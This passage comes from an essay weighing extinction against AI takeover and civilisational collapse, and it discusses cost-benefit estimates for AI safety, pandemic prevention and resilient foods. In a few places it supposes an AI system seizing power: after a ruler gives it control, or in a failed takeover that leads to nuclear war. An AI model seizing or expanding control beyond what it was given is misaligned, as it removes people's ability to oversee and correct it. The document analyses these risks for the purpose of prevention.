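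Another commenter, Rafael Ruiz, connected the dispute to how high a standard people set for the future. If almost any surviving civilization would achieve most of the value possible, extinction is the main thing to prevent. But most futures in which people survive are also great losses if only a narrow range of them would achieve that much.

Someone who prioritizes preventing extinction could question MacAskill's figure of less than 1%. One reader mentioned mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and other dangerous technologies that people might invent in the next 75 years. If the figure were 5%, events of the second kind would need to change the future's value by 10% on average to matter as much as extinction.

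Putting control first raises a harder problem, because it requires a judgment about who should have control. If an AI-run future would be 90% as good as a human one, permanently losing control would lose at most 10% as much value as extinction with no successor. If some human rulers would be worse than AI, keeping AI under human control isn't enough. One reader asked MacAskill whether AI safety would then be more about empowering the right people than about aligning the technology. People don't have to settle who should have control to agree that a lethal pandemic must not happen.

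### The case for catastrophes with survivors

Arepo wants people to work on non-extinction catastrophes almost as urgently as on extinction, and perhaps more urgently, because they are more likely. The argument depends on a low value of s, which results from shortages of fuel and metals. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, Arepo added that nobody can precisely estimate the harm from lesser catastrophes, but that this is no reason to treat it as negligible.

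Uncertainty about s strengthens this case. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that s is as low as 0.16 and otherwise takes it to be 1. Their average s is 0.83. With R at 0.95, the relative loss is 21%, four times what it would be if they dismissed Arepo's argument, and the break-even ratio falls from 20 to 5.

These figures describe a global collapse, but most disasters that kill very many people would stop well short of one. If 1 in 20 such disasters causes a collapse with a loss of 85%, and the others do no lasting harm, the average loss is about 4%. This matters particularly for AI-assisted pandemics, because Shulman thought survivors of a pandemic that killed half of all people could keep industry running, which would put both R and s close to 1. Arepo's argument applies better to an AI-assisted attack that destroyed power grids and food supplies worldwide, or to a failed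 takeover that led to nuclear war.

### The case from people alive today

People who reject all these claims about the distant future can still support spending much more on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter.

Shulman and Thornley's "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, it puts the chance of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% or more over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

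Shulman and Thornley propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They judge that this would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

American agencies value such benefits using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation uses, the package is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only their interests count. Under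 the assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points reflects a judgment that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit the present evidence. The AI part costs only about $10 billion. Using the paper's cautious figures for the value of life and the discount rate, it would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year risk by about 1 in 65,000. The pandemic part can be justified by less rare events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

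This calculation doesn't use R or s, because it doesn't count what the survivors' descendants might rebuild. Nuclear war also moves up the ranking. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%.

A person who cares mainly about the distant future might object that this test would reject refuges, shelters where a small group could survive and later rebuild, because they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley answer that governments should count what citizens will pay for moral reasons. If each American would give $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. They add that voters would never accept a policy that imposed extreme costs on them for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that many of the best measures for the distant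 future already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

This agreement between the two groups is less convincing for loss of control. A takeover that killed billions would count heavily in the calculation, but preventing a takeover that left people comfortable, or a gradual loss of control, would save no lives. The value of preventing either would depend on how much people would pay to keep a say over the future, which Shulman and Thornley don't estimate.

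### How a catastrophe could change AI development and politics

A catastrophe could also change the danger from AI without causing civilization to collapse. It could delay AI development by destroying chip factories, power stations and research teams. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, note that a nuclear war might prevent people from ever building artificial general intelligence, for better or worse.

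A delay helps only if people use the time well. Hutchinson thinks a deliberate pause in AI development would let the world prepare for many risks at once. A disaster, by contrast, would take away some of the researchers and officials who would do that work. It might even speed up AI development in the surviving countries, if their armies wanted autonomous weapons or their employers needed to replace workers who had died.

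Disasters don't reliably make governments more careful. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and not much more after Covid-19, which killed over 1.2 million Americans. One pandemic bill in 2022 contained only about $2 billion in new money, and Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from a larger bill.

A warning can sometimes do more to reduce a risk than a disaster does. In the 1980s, scientists predicted that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev named those studies as one reason. The Soviet Union was also running out of money, so the studies probably explain only part of the reduction.

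The political effects could be worse than the delay. Frightened survivors might accept emergency rule that never ended. Denkenberger and colleagues list global totalitarianism and worse values built into later AI among the ways a nuclear war could harm the distant future. A war between the United States and Russia would also do some of its worst damage to the democracies of North America and Europe, leaving other governments with more influence afterward.

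Tyranny could in turn make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a totalitarian ruler might give an AI system a great deal of control to stay in power, which would make it easier for the system to seize the rest. In that case, a war or pandemic that people had apparently recovered from could still lead to a permanent loss of human control.

Whether a disaster improves the odds with AI depends on how dangerous AI already was. Suppose a disaster makes people careful enough to cut the existential risk from AI by a fifth. If the risk was 10%, it falls to 8%, and the chance of surviving the transition to advanced AI rises from 90% to 92%, a relative gain of only about 2%. A 3% relative fall in the chance of decent government afterwards would more than cancel that gain. If the risk was 50%, it falls to 40%, and the chance of survival rises from 50% to 60%,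 a relative gain of 20%. Someone very pessimistic about AI could therefore expect some long-run benefit from a disaster. But the disaster would kill huge numbers of people, and the response to Covid-19 gives little reason to count on the extra caution.

### Work that reduces several risks

Many projects are useful whichever ranking is right. Hutchinson gives the example of protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, who might reveal either a dangerous model or an executive's plan to seize power. Monitoring wastewater could stop an engineered disease whether it would have killed a million people or everyone.

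One can value such a project by adding up its effects on each risk. If the loss is 100% for extinction with no successor, 50% for a takeover and 15% for a collapse with survivors, a project that removes 0.1 percentage points from each risk does as much good as one that removes 0.165 percentage points from extinction risk alone. Its value depends less on guesses about R, s and a than the value of a project aimed only at takeovers or only at collapses, because much of it comes from preventing extinction.

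MacAskill's *Better Futures* presents efforts to improve the future, including preventing smaller catastrophes, as complementary to preventing extinction. But *How to Make the Future Better* warns that some of its proposals might conflict with reducing existential risk. Such a conflict could arise if one government controlled all the most powerful weapons and AI systems, which would make a catastrophic war less likely but a permanent dictatorship more likely. Suppose a collapse would cause a 15% loss and a dictatorship a 50% loss. An arrangement that lowered the risk of collapse by 10 percentage points would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of dictatorship by more than 3 points.

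Preparing to survive a disaster can also help prevent one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that emergency measures against a dangerous AI system might disrupt power, food or medical supplies. Officials would be more willing to act if they knew people could get through the disruption. This benefit doesn't apply to automatic circuit breakers, because they work without anyone's permission.

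### Resilience or prevention

Resilience and prevention still compete for money. Prevention lowers the chance of a catastrophe, while resilience lowers the number of deaths or raises R. Success at one reduces the benefit of the other. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an engineered disease that has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other reduces it by only another 0.25.

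Denkenberger and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to compare the two approaches. They asked whether extra money would do more for the distant future if spent on AI safety or on resilient foods, which need less sunlight than ordinary crops. These foods include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A full-scale nuclear war could darken the sky for five to ten years. They cite an estimate that about 90% of those who survived the explosions would die if sunlight failed for five years and they had only today's stored food.

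The researchers gave each uncertain quantity a range and drew values from those ranges up to 32,000 times. One version of the model used a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk, and the other used the judgments of Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors.

| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run loss from a full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that about $100 million of preparation would avert | 30% | 20% |
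| Average time the preparation stays useful | 20 years | 75 years |
| Value of the next dollar, compared with AI safety | 400 times | 100 times |
| Value of the 100 millionth dollar, compared with AI safety | 6 times | 4 times |
| Confidence that the 100 millionth dollar beats AI safety | 84% | 93% |

The two versions differ sixfold on how much a nuclear war would damage the distant future, but both favor resilient foods. In Sandberg's version, the chance of nuclear war is about 0.5% a year, a war would cause a 7% loss, and preparation would avert 20% of that loss. Multiplying these gives a gain of 0.007 percentage points for each year of protection, which is small, but preparation also costs little.

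The result depends heavily on the low past spending on resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent. They put past spending on resilient foods at under $1 million, but judged AI safety as if it had already received $3 billion. This is why the advantage of resilient foods over AI safety drops from hundreds of times to less than ten times as resilient foods receive more money.

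They also assumed that doubling all the work on AI safety would avert about 3% of AI catastrophes. If the figure were 30%, AI safety work would be ten times as valuable. The 100 millionth dollar would then do more good in AI safety than in resilient foods in both versions, although the first dollars would still do far more good in resilient foods.

Faster AI progress weakens the case for resilient foods too. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that general AI would make these foods useful for less time, because it would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to cope. If it arrived in ten years, the foods would lose about half of their 20 years of protection in the survey version, and the ratio for the 100 millionth dollar would fall from 6 to about 3. In Sandberg's version, they would lose most of their 75 years, and the ratio would fall from 4 to about 0.5.

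Only 8 of 32 researchers answered the survey. Of those eight, four were affiliated with ALLFED, Denkenberger's organization, and two had co-written the paper. The questions assumed that nuclear war would harm the distant future and that preparation would help. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge these biases, but found that AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only after they set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's.

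A more basic problem is that the researchers modeled the two dangers as if neither affected the other. An AI takeover could make food reserves pointless, and a nuclear war could change who builds AI and when. A backup food supply might also make governments less afraid of nuclear war. The researchers allowed for this by reducing the benefit by 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's.

The foods might also not arrive in time. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines an even harder case, in which farming stops completely. It finds that, in the worst case, industrial foods might replace crops before stocks ran out, but that this is "by no means guaranteed". Producers could expand faster if they already sold such foods before the disaster, so ordinary commercial demand would be a form of preparation.

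Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that preparing for a 10% fall in world food production would save the lives of people alive today at a cost of $0.20 to $400 each. Their estimate for AI safety is $16 to $12,000. Both ranges are wide, but much of each lies below the $900 to $7,000 that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated for global health programs.

This doesn't mean that resilience should get most of the money. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues similarly compared AI safety with preparation for a disaster that shuts down industry. They were 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparation would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety, but they still concluded that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.
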